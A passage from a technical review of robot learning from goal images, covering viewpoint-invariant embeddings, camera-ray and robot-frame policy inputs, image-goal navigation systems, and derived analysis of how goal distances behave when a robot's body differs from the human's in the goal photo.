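Sermanet and colleagues also used the embedding to make a Fetch robot copy a person's posture without a reward. They trained the encoder on about two hours of people moving and three hours of the robot moving at random, filmed by three fixed cameras. They then trained a small network to predict the robot's eight joint positions from the embedding of its own image, which needs no human labelling because the robot records its joint positions. Finally, they fed in images of people, which works only if a crouching person and a lowered robot have similar embeddings.

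They had people imitate a robot and measured the error between the predicted joint positions and the robot's, as a percentage of each joint's range. Random positions gave an error of 42.4%. A network trained on robot images alone, without time-contrastive training, gave 38.8%, and adding that training reduced the error to 32.1%. This was slightly better than training on the human-labelled examples alone (33.4%), and combining all the sources gave 29.5%.

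The paper notes that "perfect imitation is not possible" because human bodies and the Fetch differ physically. Different people also imitated the robot differently. The lowest achievable error is therefore above zero, but nobody knows how far above, so the 32.1% error is hard to judge. Without human labels, the error for the joint that turns the shoulder sideways was worse than random. But the system did learn to lower the robot's torso when a person crouched, even though the person bends several joints and the robot slides one.

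The team also trained the encoder on video from 0, 60 and 120 degrees and tested it at 30, 90 and 150. The error rose, but the system kept working. Two of the new angles lie between training angles, so the test provides little evidence of how well the system would work with a phone in an arbitrary position.

### The camera goes, the body mostly stays

Time-contrastive training teaches the embedding to ignore the viewpoint much more directly than the body. Every triplet comes from one recording, so the loss never compares a person with a robot. The loss would be the same even if the embeddings of all human frames lay far from those of all robot frames. Sermanet and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that human and robot embeddings aligned. They suggest that things with similar functions and appearance end up close together even though the loss doesn't require it.

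The encoder seems to need examples of both bodies to capture the similarity between human and robot pouring. The team found that clips of robot arms were important for this, though they give no figures for an encoder trained without them. They argue that a robot is unlikely to do well if its encoder has never been trained on images of that robot's arm. This requirement is reasonable for one robot in one laboratory, but a new gripper may need new footage.

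The method also encodes the body by design. Hand pose changes from moment to moment, so it helps to tell neighbouring frames apart, and hand contact has the lowest error in the table above. The embedding of a goal image showing a person's fingers round a cup therefore contains information about the fingers as well as the cup. The training does not explicitly align human hands with robot grippers, so five fingers and two steel ones may not get the same embedding.

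### Matched starts, speeds and crops

Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, tried the frame-by-frame reward on two simulated tasks, pushing an object and opening a drawer. For each task they used three human demonstrations from a collection filmed to resemble the robot's scene. Even these demonstrations transferred poorly, especially for pushing. The researchers attribute this to slight differences in starting state, image cropping or movement speed, and conclude that all three must match almost exactly.

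The test may be unfair to the original method. Their own time-contrastive encoder learned from single-camera videos of people, and if they used the same encoder for this comparison, it never trained on a second viewpoint or on robot footage. Such an encoder would likely be sensitive to cropping. The complaint about speed holds either way, because the reward formula pairs frame 50 of the robot's attempt with frame 50 of the human's, so a robot that finds a faster way to do the task scores worse.

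Alakuijala and colleagues instead compare the robot's view with a single goal image. That removes the timing problem, but they take the image from the robot's own camera, so the goal image again has to match the robot's viewpoint.

Sermanet and colleagues name two further limitations: multi-view video is much scarcer than ordinary video, and they trained a separate encoder for each task.

### What multi-view training has become

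Changing the camera viewpoint is still a serious problem for robots that learn from images. In *InfiNoVA* (2026), a policy trained from one viewpoint succeeded in 65.3% of trials across four tasks when tested from that viewpoint, but in 7.5% when tested from random ones. Adding artificially generated views to the training data raised the success rate from random viewpoints to 40.5%.

Researchers still use contrastive training, which pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart, but they have largely changed what counts as a match. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, sorts the uses of contrastive training in manipulation into five groups, none of which is defined by synchronised cameras. Much of the newer work matches examples using the robot's own records instead of time.

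*CLASS* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) treats two images as matching if similar sequences of actions followed them, even in different demonstrations. In one test, which comes close to using a goal distance, the robot finds the stored images whose embeddings are nearest to that of its current view and repeats the actions that followed them. In a task of fitting a square nut over a rod, this succeeded in 93% of trials with a fixed camera and 70% when the camera's position varied and the camera moved during the task. With a single-view time-contrastive encoder, success fell from 53% to 7%. The search also used the robot's readings of its own position, so these results don't depend on the images alone.

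*Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) matches images by how similar the robot's current position is. It adds this as a second training objective to a large model that turns images and typed instructions into actions. With 30 demonstrations per task in a simulated kitchen, success rose from 48.2% to 53.0%, compared with 50.0% for multi-view time-contrastive training and 50.3% for the single-view variant. The second camera didn't improve success here, but the test wasn't designed to measure robustness to a new viewpoint. The time-contrastive variants also took almost three times the computation of the unmodified model, because they processed extra images as positives and negatives.

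Jeong, Chun and Kim (2026), in *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions*, argue that control doesn't require an embedding of the whole scene to be independent of the camera. They align only latent actions, which are compact codes for the change between two frames, and treat codes as matching when the robot's recorded actions were similar. In simulation, they trained on ten viewpoints and tested on 15 others. From the new viewpoints, their method's success rate at stacking three blocks was 53.7%, compared with 23.7% for a standard image encoder and 10.4% for *CLASS*. On the nut task, its success rate dropped from 69.0% at familiar viewpoints to 19.8% at new ones, so precise tasks remain difficult.

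Other work keeps the synchronised cameras but drops the pulling and pushing. *MVP-LAM* (2026) infers a latent action from one camera's video and uses it to predict the next frame of the other's. Information about the first camera's viewpoint would only make that prediction worse, so training discourages the latent action from including it. Hausdörfer, Minzenmay and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos*, feed both views into the network together, because movement towards or away from a camera is hard to measure with that camera alone. In their simulations, adding a second viewpoint to the training videos helped more than adding as many as four more types of robot. On a real robot, their policy, which also used demonstrations by a human hand, had a success rate 20 points higher than a policy trained on robot actions alone.

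*OC-VLA++* (2026) deals with the shortage of multi-view video by generating the second view. It estimates the scene's 3D shape from one calibrated image, then redraws the scene from a nearby camera position.

These methods mostly produce better policies rather than a goal distance that works across cameras. A latent action describes the change between two frames from the same camera, whereas a goal image shows a state. If the current frame came from the fixed camera and the goal from a phone, the change between them would include the switch between cameras.

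### PAIR

The most direct successor to compare itself with time-contrastive training is Lee, Kang and colleagues' *PAIR* (2026), from the group behind *CLASS*. It matches images by proprioception, the robot's internal measurement of its own position. For images $i$ and $j$, the difference between the robot's states is

$$D_{ij} = \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert_2 + \lambda_q\, d_q(q_i, q_j) + |g_i - g_j|$$

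where $p$ is the gripper's position, $q$ its orientation, $g$ the width of its opening, $d_q$ the angle between two orientations, and $\lambda_q$ a weight of 0.05. Only the closest 2.5% of pairs count as matches, and their weight falls from 1 for the closest to 0 at the cutoff. Training pulls their embeddings together and pushes the others apart, while the policy learns to imitate recorded actions as usual.

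Matching by position alone can give the encoder contradictory training signals. The gripper's appearance depends mainly on its position relative to the camera, but the robot measures the gripper's position relative to the robot's base. If the camera and the gripper both move 20 cm to the right, the gripper looks much the same but its measured position has changed by 20 cm. The loss then pushes the embeddings of two similar images apart without giving the encoder the camera position that explains the difference.

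*PAIR* supplies this information as camera rays. For each image patch, the encoder also receives the line in space along which the camera recorded it, written as six numbers relative to the gripper and another six relative to the robot's base. The table shows success rates in simulation, without and with rays. The first two tasks used several camera views in training. Each rate is for the best of five saved versions of the policy, averaged over three training runs.

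| Training objective | Square nut | Two-armed cube transfer | LIBERO, average of four task sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.9 / 24.1 | 55.7 / 66.3 | 81.4 / 83.3 |
| With time-contrastive loss | 28.0 / 32.3 | 58.7 / 70.0 | 80.6 / 84.0 |
| With *PAIR*'s loss | 34.7 / 38.5 | 51.0 / 74.0 | 83.9 / 88.9 |

*PAIR* came first in all three with rays, but was the worst of the three methods on the cube transfer without them. The time-contrastive loss also did better with rays, so its weaker results without them may have been partly due to missing information about the camera. It needed about eight times the computation of imitation alone, compared with three and a half times for *PAIR*.

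In tests on a real Franka arm, Lee and colleagues moved the cameras before every trial. *PAIR* with rays completed 57.8% of 90 trials, compared with 38.9% without rays and about 32% for imitation with rays. The tests did not include time-contrastive training.

*PAIR*'s matching rule would be a poor basis for a goal distance by itself, because it pulls together images that show the same robot state even if the objects have moved. For example, if the arm is in its resting position in both images, the rule pulls together one with the cup on the shelf and one with the cup still on the table. This does little harm to a policy, which has to keep track of the cup to imitate the recorded actions, but a planner that relied on this distance could treat the task as complete at the start. Time-contrastive training would push the same two images apart if they came from one recording.

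A person's hand doesn't provide readings of its position or grip width, and *PAIR* needs both, along with each camera's position. Lee and colleagues measured the camera positions with printed markers and left training across different bodies to future work.

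## Using camera geometry to relate the goal view to the robot's view

A robot can represent the goal image's viewpoint instead of ignoring it. Its software works out where the phone was when it took the image and uses that position to calculate what the robot's own camera would record in the goal state.

In the cup and shelf example, the phone is 20 cm to the right of camera A. The cup is 24 pixels left of centre in the phone's picture, and the software has to find where the cup appears in camera A's picture.

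This calculation needs the phone's position and also the cup's distance $Z$. With $Z$ in centimetres, the cup's place in camera A's picture is

$$u_A = -24 + \frac{5120}{Z}$$

pixels from the centre. That gives the correct 40 pixels at the true distance of 80 cm, but 104 at 40 cm and only 8 at 160 cm. One pixel of a goal photo fixes a line through the room, and something else has to say where on that line the cup is. A depth sensor can do it, or the robot can find the same shelf in both pictures.

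### Goal photos from a user's camera

Most work on goal photos from other cameras concerns mobile robots that search a building. In the usual version of this task, the goal image comes from a copy of the robot's own camera at a random place. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (Krantz, Lee and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the goal image as a photo taken by the person setting the task. In its simulated homes, the goal camera is 0.8 to 1.5 m above the floor and up to 2 m from an object such as a bed or a chair, on any side of it, with a horizontal field of view of 60 to 120 degrees. The robot's camera is at 1.31 m and has a field of view of 58 degrees. A policy trained by reinforcement learning for 3.5 billion steps found the object in only 5.5% of episodes in new homes. The difference between the cameras may not be the main reason, because the policy did well in its training homes.

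Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *RSRNav*. They trained navigation policies only on "agent-matched" goal images, taken with the robot's camera settings, and tested them on "user-matched" goal images, with heights and fields of view drawn from the ranges above and a tilt of up to 5 degrees. A third test allowed tilts of up to 45 degrees. The table shows success rates in unfamiliar simulated buildings for RSRNav and two earlier systems.

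| System | Agent-matched | User-matched | User-matched, steep tilts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZER | 29.2% | 15.7% | 13.5% |
| FGPrompt | 90.4% | 76.0% | 31.2% |
| RSRNav | 91.1% | 83.2% | 40.2% |

RSRNav lost 8 points with an ordinary user's camera and another 43 when the tilt increased. Only the tilt range differs between the last two columns, so tilt accounts for the second drop. A steeply tilted photo may show little except floor or ceiling. Even when RSRNav reached user-matched goals, it took less direct routes.

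Its advantage over the older systems comes from how it compares the pictures. Unlike V-JEPA 2-AC's goal distance, which pairs only matching cells, RSRNav can compare every cell with every other. With $F_g(i)$ for the features of cell $i$ in the goal image and $F_t(j)$ for those of cell $j$ in the current one, it computes

$$C(i,j) = \langle F_g(i), F_t(j) \rangle$$

If a cup is in column 7 of the goal photo and column 11 of the robot's picture, the pair (7, 11) gets a high value, and the policy can learn how such an offset should affect its next turn. In a shortened training run with agent-matched goals, the success rate was 53.6% when comparing only matching cells and 79.4% when comparing all pairs.

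The final version keeps only nearby pairs but compares them at three resolutions, so the coarser resolutions still cover large offsets. With the same short training, it reached 86.2% on agent-matched goals and 69.2% on user-matched ones. The richer comparison therefore raises success in both conditions but leaves a 17-point gap between them. Its output is input to a trained policy, not a single number that a planner could minimise.

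### Which differences a warp can remove

Software can undo a camera's tilt and field of view exactly, without knowing anything about the scene. *CanonNav* does this for the robot's own camera. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *CanonNav*, move each pixel $(u,v)$ to the place where a level, standard camera at the same spot would have recorded it:

$$(\tilde u, \tilde v, 1)^\top \propto \tilde K R^{-1} K^{-1} (u, v, 1)^\top$$

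Here $K$ contains the real camera's focal length and image centre, $\tilde K$ contains those of the standard camera, and $R$ is the tilt. The formula doesn't depend on distance, so it works for both the cup and the wall behind it. No such formula exists for a camera that has changed position, because near objects then shift more in the image than far ones.

A difference in camera height is a change of position, but it can be corrected for points on a flat floor, because a floor point's position in the image depends only on its distance divided by the camera's height. For example, a point 2 m ahead of a camera 1 m above the floor appears at the same place in the image as a point 1 m ahead of a camera 0.5 m above the floor. CanonNav predicts its path in units of camera height and then multiplies by the real height.

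In a simulated city with targets 20 m apart, CanonNav succeeded in 86.4% of trials, averaged over several camera set-ups, compared with 71.2% for the best competitor, which also had depth images. The warp's share of this gain is unknown, because CanonNav also trains on extra signals about safe ground. CanonNav's goals are coordinates, but the same warp would apply to a goal photo if the phone's tilt and focal length were known. It could straighten the tilted photos that RSRNav handled badly, although it can't restore the part of the room outside the frame.

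### Standing where the photographer stood, or finding what they photographed

A user's goal photo can mean that a mobile robot should go to the place where the photographer stood or to the object in the picture. RSRNav's tests use the first meaning and count a run as successful if the robot stops within 1 m of the photographer's position on the floor, whichever way it faces. Krantz and colleagues chose the second, because a person can photograph the same armchair from many places and usually doesn't care about any of them.

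*Instance-aware Exploration-Verification-Exploitation for Instance ImageGoal Navigation* (2024) distinguishes between recognising an object from other viewpoints and maximising the similarity between the robot's view and the goal image. Minimising a goal distance is an example of the second. If someone photographs a chair from above head height, a low robot can reach the same spot on the floor, but its camera can't take the same picture. The goal embedding then lies outside the robot's reachable set, and a robot that stops only when the match is close may drive past the chair.

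One solution is to locate the photographed object on a map. Krantz, Gervet and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating to Objects Specified by Images*, did this with Mod-IIN, a system built from existing components without further training. As the robot explores, the system looks for distinctive points that appear in both the goal photo and the current image, and adds up the confidence scores of the matches. Once the total passes a threshold, it keeps the matched points that lie on the photographed object, uses the robot's depth camera to measure how far away they are, and marks them on the map for the robot to drive to. Mod-IIN succeeded in 56% of simulated episodes, compared with 25% for the best competing policy, and in 88% of trials with a real robot in a home and an office.

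Camera geometry can relate the two views only while they share enough recognisable points. Narasimhan, Lisondra and colleagues (2025) made a harder test set for *SplatSearch* by moving the goal cameras around the objects and as high as 2 m, and Mod-IIN's success rate fell to 22%. Their own system renders views from positions the robot cannot occupy.

1. As the robot drives, SplatSearch builds a 3D model of the room from its colour and depth images. The model consists of many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs, a technique known as Gaussian splatting, and software can draw it from any position.
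2. When the robot has observed an object of the right type from enough places, the system draws eight views of it from points on a hemisphere around and above it.
3. These drawings have holes where the robot has not yet looked. An image-generating model fills them in, guided by a real picture of the object.
4. A matching program counts the points that each completed view shares with the goal photo. If the best count passes a threshold, the robot drives to the object's position in the 3D model. Otherwise it explores further, with a preference for areas near promising objects.

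Narasimhan and colleagues ran 100 episodes on each test set.

| System | Standard goal photos | Harder viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Mod-IIN | 56% | 22% |
| UniGoal | 69% | 59% |
| SplatSearch, comparing only real camera images | 62% | 43% |
| SplatSearch, leaving the holes unfilled | 65% | 58% |
| SplatSearch | 70% | 63% |

Drawing the unreachable views added 20 points on the harder set, and most of that gain remained when the holes in those views were left unfilled. SplatSearch's lead over UniGoal, which uses a language model to reason about the objects in a scene, is too small to mean much with 100 episodes. On a real wheeled robot, SplatSearch found the target in 19 of 25 trials (76%), compared with 15 (60%) without filling the holes.

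The filled-in parts are guesses, and a bad guess could make the wrong chair resemble the right one. The harm is limited because the system uses the drawings only to decide whether an object is the one in the photo, and it gets the destination from the robot's own measurements.

A robot arm under a fixed camera can't move the camera to where the phone took the goal image, so the image can only mean that the arm should reproduce the arrangement of objects it shows.

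### ROCKET-2: a target marked in the person's own view

A photo also doesn't show which of the things in it matters. *ROCKET-2* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025) lets a person mark the target. Its agent plays the video game Minecraft, receiving the same images as a human player and acting through mouse and keyboard. The person picks a view, outlines the target in it and chooses a type of interaction, such as approaching, mining or hunting. The agent then has to find that target from wherever it is.

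The network divides the goal view and the agent's current view into 196 patches each. A frozen DINO encoder, from the same family as those in the planners above, summarises each patch, and a small second encoder adds the person's mark to the patches of the goal view. A transformer then processes all 392 patches together. In a transformer, every patch can draw on information from every other, so the network can relate a house in one view to the same house in the other. A second transformer combines the results for up to 128 recent frames, which helps the agent keep track of a target that has gone out of sight. The network outputs the next action, the target's position in the agent's view, and whether the target is visible there.

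The training data are recordings of people playing. Wherever a player interacts with an object, a program outlines the object and tracks it backwards through the earlier frames. Every frame with an outline in the resulting clip shows the same object, so any of them can serve as the goal view for the whole clip. The network learns to imitate the player's actions and to predict, for each frame, whether the object is in view and where the centre of its outline is.

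Over three tasks (reaching a house in a village, mining an emerald and opening the left of two chests), training by imitation alone gave an average success rate of 65%. Also predicting visibility raised this to 71%, and adding the position prediction raised it to 94%. A player's keystrokes apparently contain too little information to teach a network how two views of the same scene relate.

In one demonstration, the goal is a hay bale behind a house. The person's view shows both, but the agent starts on the opposite side and sees only the house. It walks round the house, its visibility estimate rises and it finds the bale. It went round different sides on different runs. A goal distance would help little here, because nothing in the agent's first image resembles the bale, and walking towards it doesn't at first make the agent's view more like the person's. In another case, the agent used the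 surroundings to pick the right one of two similar trees.

These are single cases, however, and the benchmark tested something easier. ROCKET-2 generally matched or beat the best success rates of its predecessor, ROCKET-1, on 12 Minecraft tasks while running three to six times as fast. In those runs, a program marked the target in one of the agent's own earlier frames, so the goal view was out of date but came from the same camera and body.

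When the two views differed greatly, the agent sometimes stopped one step short of its target. Replacing the goal view with the agent's current one helped. Cai and colleagues attribute the problem to too little variety of viewpoint in the training clips. A mark on an object also identifies only what to act on, not what the result should look like. For the cup, the person would have to mark the empty spot on the shelf as well.

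### When the robot's own camera moves

Most robot-arm research on viewpoint changes tests a moved observation camera rather than a mismatched goal image. In the studies below, a policy learns from demonstrations filmed from some camera positions and then has to work with a camera in another. The task is fixed in advance or given as a typed instruction, and there is no goal image. The results are therefore relevant to the kind of fault behind V-JEPA 2-AC's rotated movements.

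#### Camera rays

The most direct remedy is to tell the network where its camera is. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, do so pixel by pixel, with the same kind of ray that *PAIR* later used. The six numbers that describe each pixel's line in space are

$$r = (d,\; p \times d)$$

where $d$ is the line's direction and $p$ any point on it. The second part is the same whichever point one picks. For camera A and the phone 20 cm to its right, the central pixels have the same direction, (0, 0, 1). If camera A is at the origin, the second part is (0, 0, 0) for camera A and (0, −20, 0) for the phone, so the distance between the cameras appears directly in the input.

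Jiang and colleagues tested three kinds of policy on six simulated tasks with varied camera positions. Giving the network a ray for every pixel raised the success rate in all 18 combinations of policy and task, by 0.4 to 34.8 percentage points. On the block-lifting task, one standard policy's success rate rose from 33.6% to 60.6%. Giving the network the camera's position as a single extra input instead had no observable benefit.

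They also tested how a policy without rays can work at all, using two versions of each task. In one, the robot always stood at the same place on the table, so the table's edges and the floor revealed where the camera was. In the other, the robot's place on the table and the table's place on the floor both varied. Policies without rays did worse in the second version on all six tasks, evidently because they had been inferring the camera's position from the table and floor. The rays also helped most in that version.

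This is close to the problem of a robot base that is out of frame, which Assran and colleagues suspected was causing their model's rotation errors. The study did not test that case separately, since it removed background clues but left the robot in the picture.

#### Positions in the robot's frame

In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) use a cabinet-opening task in which two cameras look over the robot's shoulder from random positions, where the robot is harder to locate in the image. They argue that a policy needs the location, relative to the robot, of whatever each part of the image shows, and doesn't need the camera's location.

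Their policy, VGP, takes the distance at the centre of each image patch from a depth map and converts it, using the camera's known position, into coordinates measured from the robot's base. The gripper and the planned movements get coordinates in the same frame. The network takes these in through rotary encoding, which turns pairs of numbers in each summary by an angle proportional to the coordinate. If $R(\theta)$ is a rotation by $\theta$ and $\omega$ a fixed rate, two summaries $q$ and $k$ at positions $x$ and $x'$ compare as

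$$\bigl(R(\omega x)\,q\bigr)^\top \bigl(R(\omega x')\,k\bigr) = q^\top R\bigl(\omega(x'-x)\bigr)\,k$$

Only the difference $x'-x$ remains on the right-hand side, so the cup's position relative to the gripper enters the comparison in the same way for every camera.

The table compares this with three alternatives that share the rest of the design. The cabinet score is how far the door opened, as a percentage of how far the demonstrator opened it. The last column averages this score with success rates on two of Jiang and colleagues' tasks.

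| Information about the camera | Cabinet, fixed cameras | Cabinet, random cameras | Three tasks, random cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 39.5 | 44.1 |
| Rays | 63.6 | 39.5 | 43.4 |
| Scene redrawn from standard viewpoints | 59.1 | 52.8 | 48.9 |
| Positions in the robot's frame (VGP) | 69.1 | 64.4 | 63.5 |

VGP lost less than five points when the cameras moved. With cameras outside the training range, it still scored 51.4 on the cabinet, compared with 29.8 for rays.

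In this study the rays did not help, which conflicts with Jiang and colleagues' results. This is possibly because Nakura and colleagues also gave every policy the gripper's measured position and, for the cabinet, a wrist camera, which may have supplied the information that the rays supplied elsewhere. VGP also had depth maps, which the ray-based policy did not, so the fairest comparison is with the redrawn views, which need depth too. VGP still scored almost 15 points higher than the redrawn views on average.

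#### Extra views for training

Another approach varies the training images without changing the network. *InfiNoVA* films each demonstration with five synchronised cameras and reconstructs every moment as a 3D scene of coloured blobs, as SplatSearch does. It then renders each scene from up to 15 new camera positions and keeps the recorded actions as labels.

Adding the drawn views to real ones raised the success rate in a test on picking and placing a cube. From random camera positions, a policy trained on one camera succeeded in 6% of trials, one trained on all five real cameras in 24%, and one trained with the drawn views in 40%.

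The generated images have to show the scene correctly. With VISTA, an earlier method that generates each new view from a single picture, average success on four tasks was 7.5%, no better than without extra views. Some of its images lacked the cube, and one showed a second cube on the table while the gripper held the first. A policy trained on such images learns to link the recorded action to a situation that never occurred.

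#### Object and gripper positions as a training exercise

*VIEWPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses geometry only during training. The policy learns actions from demonstrations recorded by one fixed camera and a wrist camera. Using pictures from many simulated viewpoints, it also learns to estimate the position and orientation of the object and the gripper relative to the fixed camera or its simulated counterpart. In use, it receives only ordinary camera images.

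In simulation, average success over five tasks from new viewpoints rose from 37.4% to 78.4%. Practising on the object alone gave 55.2% and on the gripper alone 45.2%. Tu and colleagues suggest that the object specifies what to act on and the gripper what acts. Geometry offers a further reason. Write the poses (positions and orientations) of gripper and object in the camera's frame as matrices $T_g$ and $T_o$. The object's pose relative to the gripper is $T_g^{-1}T_o$. Moving the camera multiplies both matrices by the same matrix $M$, and

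$$(M T_g)^{-1}(M T_o) = T_g^{-1} M^{-1} M\, T_o = T_g^{-1} T_o$$

The camera cancels out, but only if the network has both poses.

On a real two-armed robot, Tu and colleagues ran 160 trials per method over four tasks and four new camera positions. They also trained their method on object poses that existing vision programs had estimated in the real demonstration images.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
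| Fixed-view demonstrations only | 3.1% |
| With simulated actions | 17.5% |
| With object poses in real images | 28.1% |
| With object and gripper poses in simulation | 28.8% |
| With views generated by VISTA | 30.6% |
| With both kinds of pose (*VIEWPACT*) | 68.1% |

*VIEWPACT* succeeded in 78.8% of trials after smaller camera moves and 57.5% after larger ones. VISTA was the best alternative in these tests, although it had no successes in *InfiNoVA*'s. The two teams used different robots, policies and fine-tuning data, so VISTA's usefulness probably depends on how well its generated images suit the scene.

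### What carries over to a goal photo

None of these policies takes a phone photo as input, so as they stand, they couldn't use one to put the cup in the right place. Some of the geometry still applies to phone photos, but with extra requirements.

With robot-frame positions, a planner could compare the goal and the current image by place in the room instead of by cell. When the cup is in the right spot, it would get the same coordinates in the phone's photo and camera A's image, and the goal distance could have its minimum there. But the robot would need the phone's position and a depth map for the photo. VGP tolerated the calibration errors that Nakura and colleagues expect in practice, about 1 cm and 1 degree, but was more sensitive to errors in depth. A phone in someone's hand is harder to locate than a camera on a stand. A 5-degree error in the phone's estimated direction would place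 a cup 80 cm away 7 cm from its true position.

*InfiNoVA*'s drawn views could also be used to train an encoder. They show one moment from many positions, and time-contrastive training needs such images, which are scarce. The resulting encoder might tolerate a phone's viewpoint without anyone measuring where the phone was, at least within the range of the drawn views.

The cancellation that may help *VIEWPACT* also works for the cup and the shelf. If software estimates the poses of both in the phone's photo, it can compute the cup's pose relative to the shelf, and the phone's position cancels out. The robot then finds the shelf with its own camera and works out where the cup should go. If the cup should be 10 cm from the shelf's reference point, an error of 5 degrees in the shelf's orientation would now displace it by less than 1 cm. Someone still has to specify that the cup and the shelf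 are the relevant objects, as the person does in ROCKET-2 by marking the target. A hand in the photo wouldn't affect the calculation as long as it didn't hide the cup.

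## What a planner attempts when its body cannot reproduce part of the goal

A planner that compares whole embeddings also compares the hand in the goal photo with the robot's gripper. The robot has no fingers to put around the cup, so the goal distance can't fall to zero. The planner still picks the outcome the robot can produce whose embedding is nearest to the goal's. That may be a cup in the right place, an arm that resembles the person's while the cup is still on the table, or something in between.

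### The nearest reachable embedding

If $\mathcal{R}$ is the robot's reachable set, a planner with a perfect world model and a perfect search ends at

$$z^\star = \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{R}} \lVert z - z_g \rVert$$

and the residual distance is $\lVert z^\star - z_g \rVert$. To work out where $z^\star$ lies, suppose that the embedding has an object part, which depends only on the cup and the shelf, and a body part, which depends only on the arm or hand. Real encoders don't separate the two so neatly. With this split, the squared distance has two terms:

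$$\lVert z - z_g \rVert_2^2 = \lVert z^{\text{obj}} - z_g^{\text{obj}} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert z^{\text{body}} - z_g^{\text{body}} \rVert_2^2$$

The body term may be the same for every plan. For example, the embedding might contain a feature for skin, which no picture of a steel gripper has. If the parts of the embeddings that represent the body always differ by $c$, every plan's squared distance rises by $c^2$ and the plans' ranking stays the same. The robot puts the cup where it would have put it with a matched goal, and only the residual distance grows, from zero to $c$. Such a goal does less harm than one from a second camera, which can change which plan has the smallest distance.

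This result is fragile, because the world model also has to predict the body part. If its prediction is off by $\varepsilon$, the body term becomes $c^2 + 2c\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$. With $c = 3$, an error of 0.1 adds 0.61, compared with 0.01 for a matched goal. A cup that is 0.7 from its goal adds only 0.49, so the planner could choose that outcome over one with the cup in place and a body error of 0.1. With L1 distance, the same error would add 0.1 whatever the value of $c$.

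Sometimes the robot can match part of the posture without making the task harder. If the person in the photo holds the cup from above, the gripper may be able to do so as easily as from the side. The planner then chooses the grip from above, which looks more like the person's and still completes the task. Matching the grip might even help if the person reached from above because another cup stood in the way.

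The remaining possibility is that matching one part of the goal image makes another part harder to match. Suppose the person's forearm enters the picture from the right, while the robot's base is bolted down on the left. The more closely the robot's arm copies the line of the person's forearm, the less its gripper extends towards the shelf.

### How much of the task remains undone

The simplest model of this conflict has a single number $b$ between 0 and 1, which measures both the similarity of the postures and the share of the task left undone. The planner minimises

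$$J = b^2 + w(1-b)^2$$

where $w$ is the cost of a complete mismatch in posture relative to the cost of not doing the task at all. Setting the derivative $2b - 2w(1-b)$ to zero gives

$$b = \frac{w}{1+w}$$

| $w$ | Share of the task left undone | $J$ at that point | $J$ with the task finished | $J$ with the posture fully copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
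| 4 | 80% | 0.80 | 4 | 1 |

If a cup has to travel 30 cm, the planner would stop it 6, 15 or 24 cm short. It leaves some of the task undone even when the body counts for little, because the first term is almost flat near $b = 0$. Stopping a centimetre short barely increases that term, while the gain in posture is proportional to $w$. As with a goal from a second camera, replanning doesn't help.

With L1 distance, the robot no longer compromises. The objective $J = b + w(1-b)$ is linear in $b$, so its minimum is at one end of the range. The robot finishes the task if $w$ is below 1, and copies the posture without doing any of the task if $w$ is above 1. V-JEPA 2-AC uses L1 distance, but its embedding has hundreds of thousands of numbers that change at different stages of a movement, so a mixed result seems more likely there than in this model.

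### A distance that rewards half a movement

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Take an embedding with one object feature, which records how far the cup has moved, and one body feature, and let the goal be $(1, 1)$. The robot's gripper produces the body feature at only half strength, whatever the robot does, so the reachable embeddings are $(x, 0.5)$. Their cosine similarity to the goal is

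$$\frac{x + 0.5}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{x^2 + 0.25}}$$

The similarity reaches its maximum of 1 at $x = 0.5$, where the two vectors point the same way, so a planner that maximises it moves the cup half the intended distance. Moving the cup all the way lowers the similarity to 0.95. The squared distance, $(x-1)^2 + 0.25$, has its minimum at $x = 1$, so a planner that minimises it moves the cup to the right place, with a residual distance of 0.5.

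If the gripper doesn't produce the body feature at all, the cosine similarity is 0.71 for every positive $x$, so the planner can't use it to choose between positive displacements. The effect arises only when the object and body features are in the same vector, as in a pooled embedding. If the software computes the similarity for each cell separately and averages the results, a mismatch in the hand's cell can't shift the best position of a cup in another cell.

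### When the goal counts as reached

After each movement, *Demo-JEPA* computes the distance between the new embedding and the current translated goal. The robot moves on to the next part of the demonstration only if this distance is below a fixed threshold, and otherwise keeps planning towards the same goal. If the goal were an untranslated picture of a hand, and the distance stayed above the threshold because the robot's body looks different, the robot would never move on, however well it had placed the cup.

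A higher threshold would have to be set very precisely. If the residual distance is 3 and an object error of up to 1 is acceptable, the threshold should be $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2} \approx 3.16$, only 5% above the residual. With that threshold, the robot never moves on if the next goal photo has a residual of 3.2, and it accepts an object error of almost 1.5 if the residual is 2.8. With the cosine similarity above, the robot could instead move on too early, because the similarity is perfect when the cup is only halfway to its goal position.

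If the residual is known and constant, subtracting a baseline can remove it, as Alakuijala and colleagues do with their learned distance. The planner can also stop when the distance no longer falls, but the distance also stops falling at a compromise between posture and task. A planner can get stuck with a matched goal too. In tests on sixteen simulated manipulation tasks, *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that planning worked only if the goal was about as many steps away as the planner looked ahead. A robot may therefore stall because its goal is too many steps away, rather than because its body can't reach it.

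### How much the body counts in real embeddings

These results are all derived, and how far they apply depends on the weight $w$ in real encoders. No study seems to have measured $w$ for a human hand in the goal image, but several have measured how strongly the robot's own body affects the distance.

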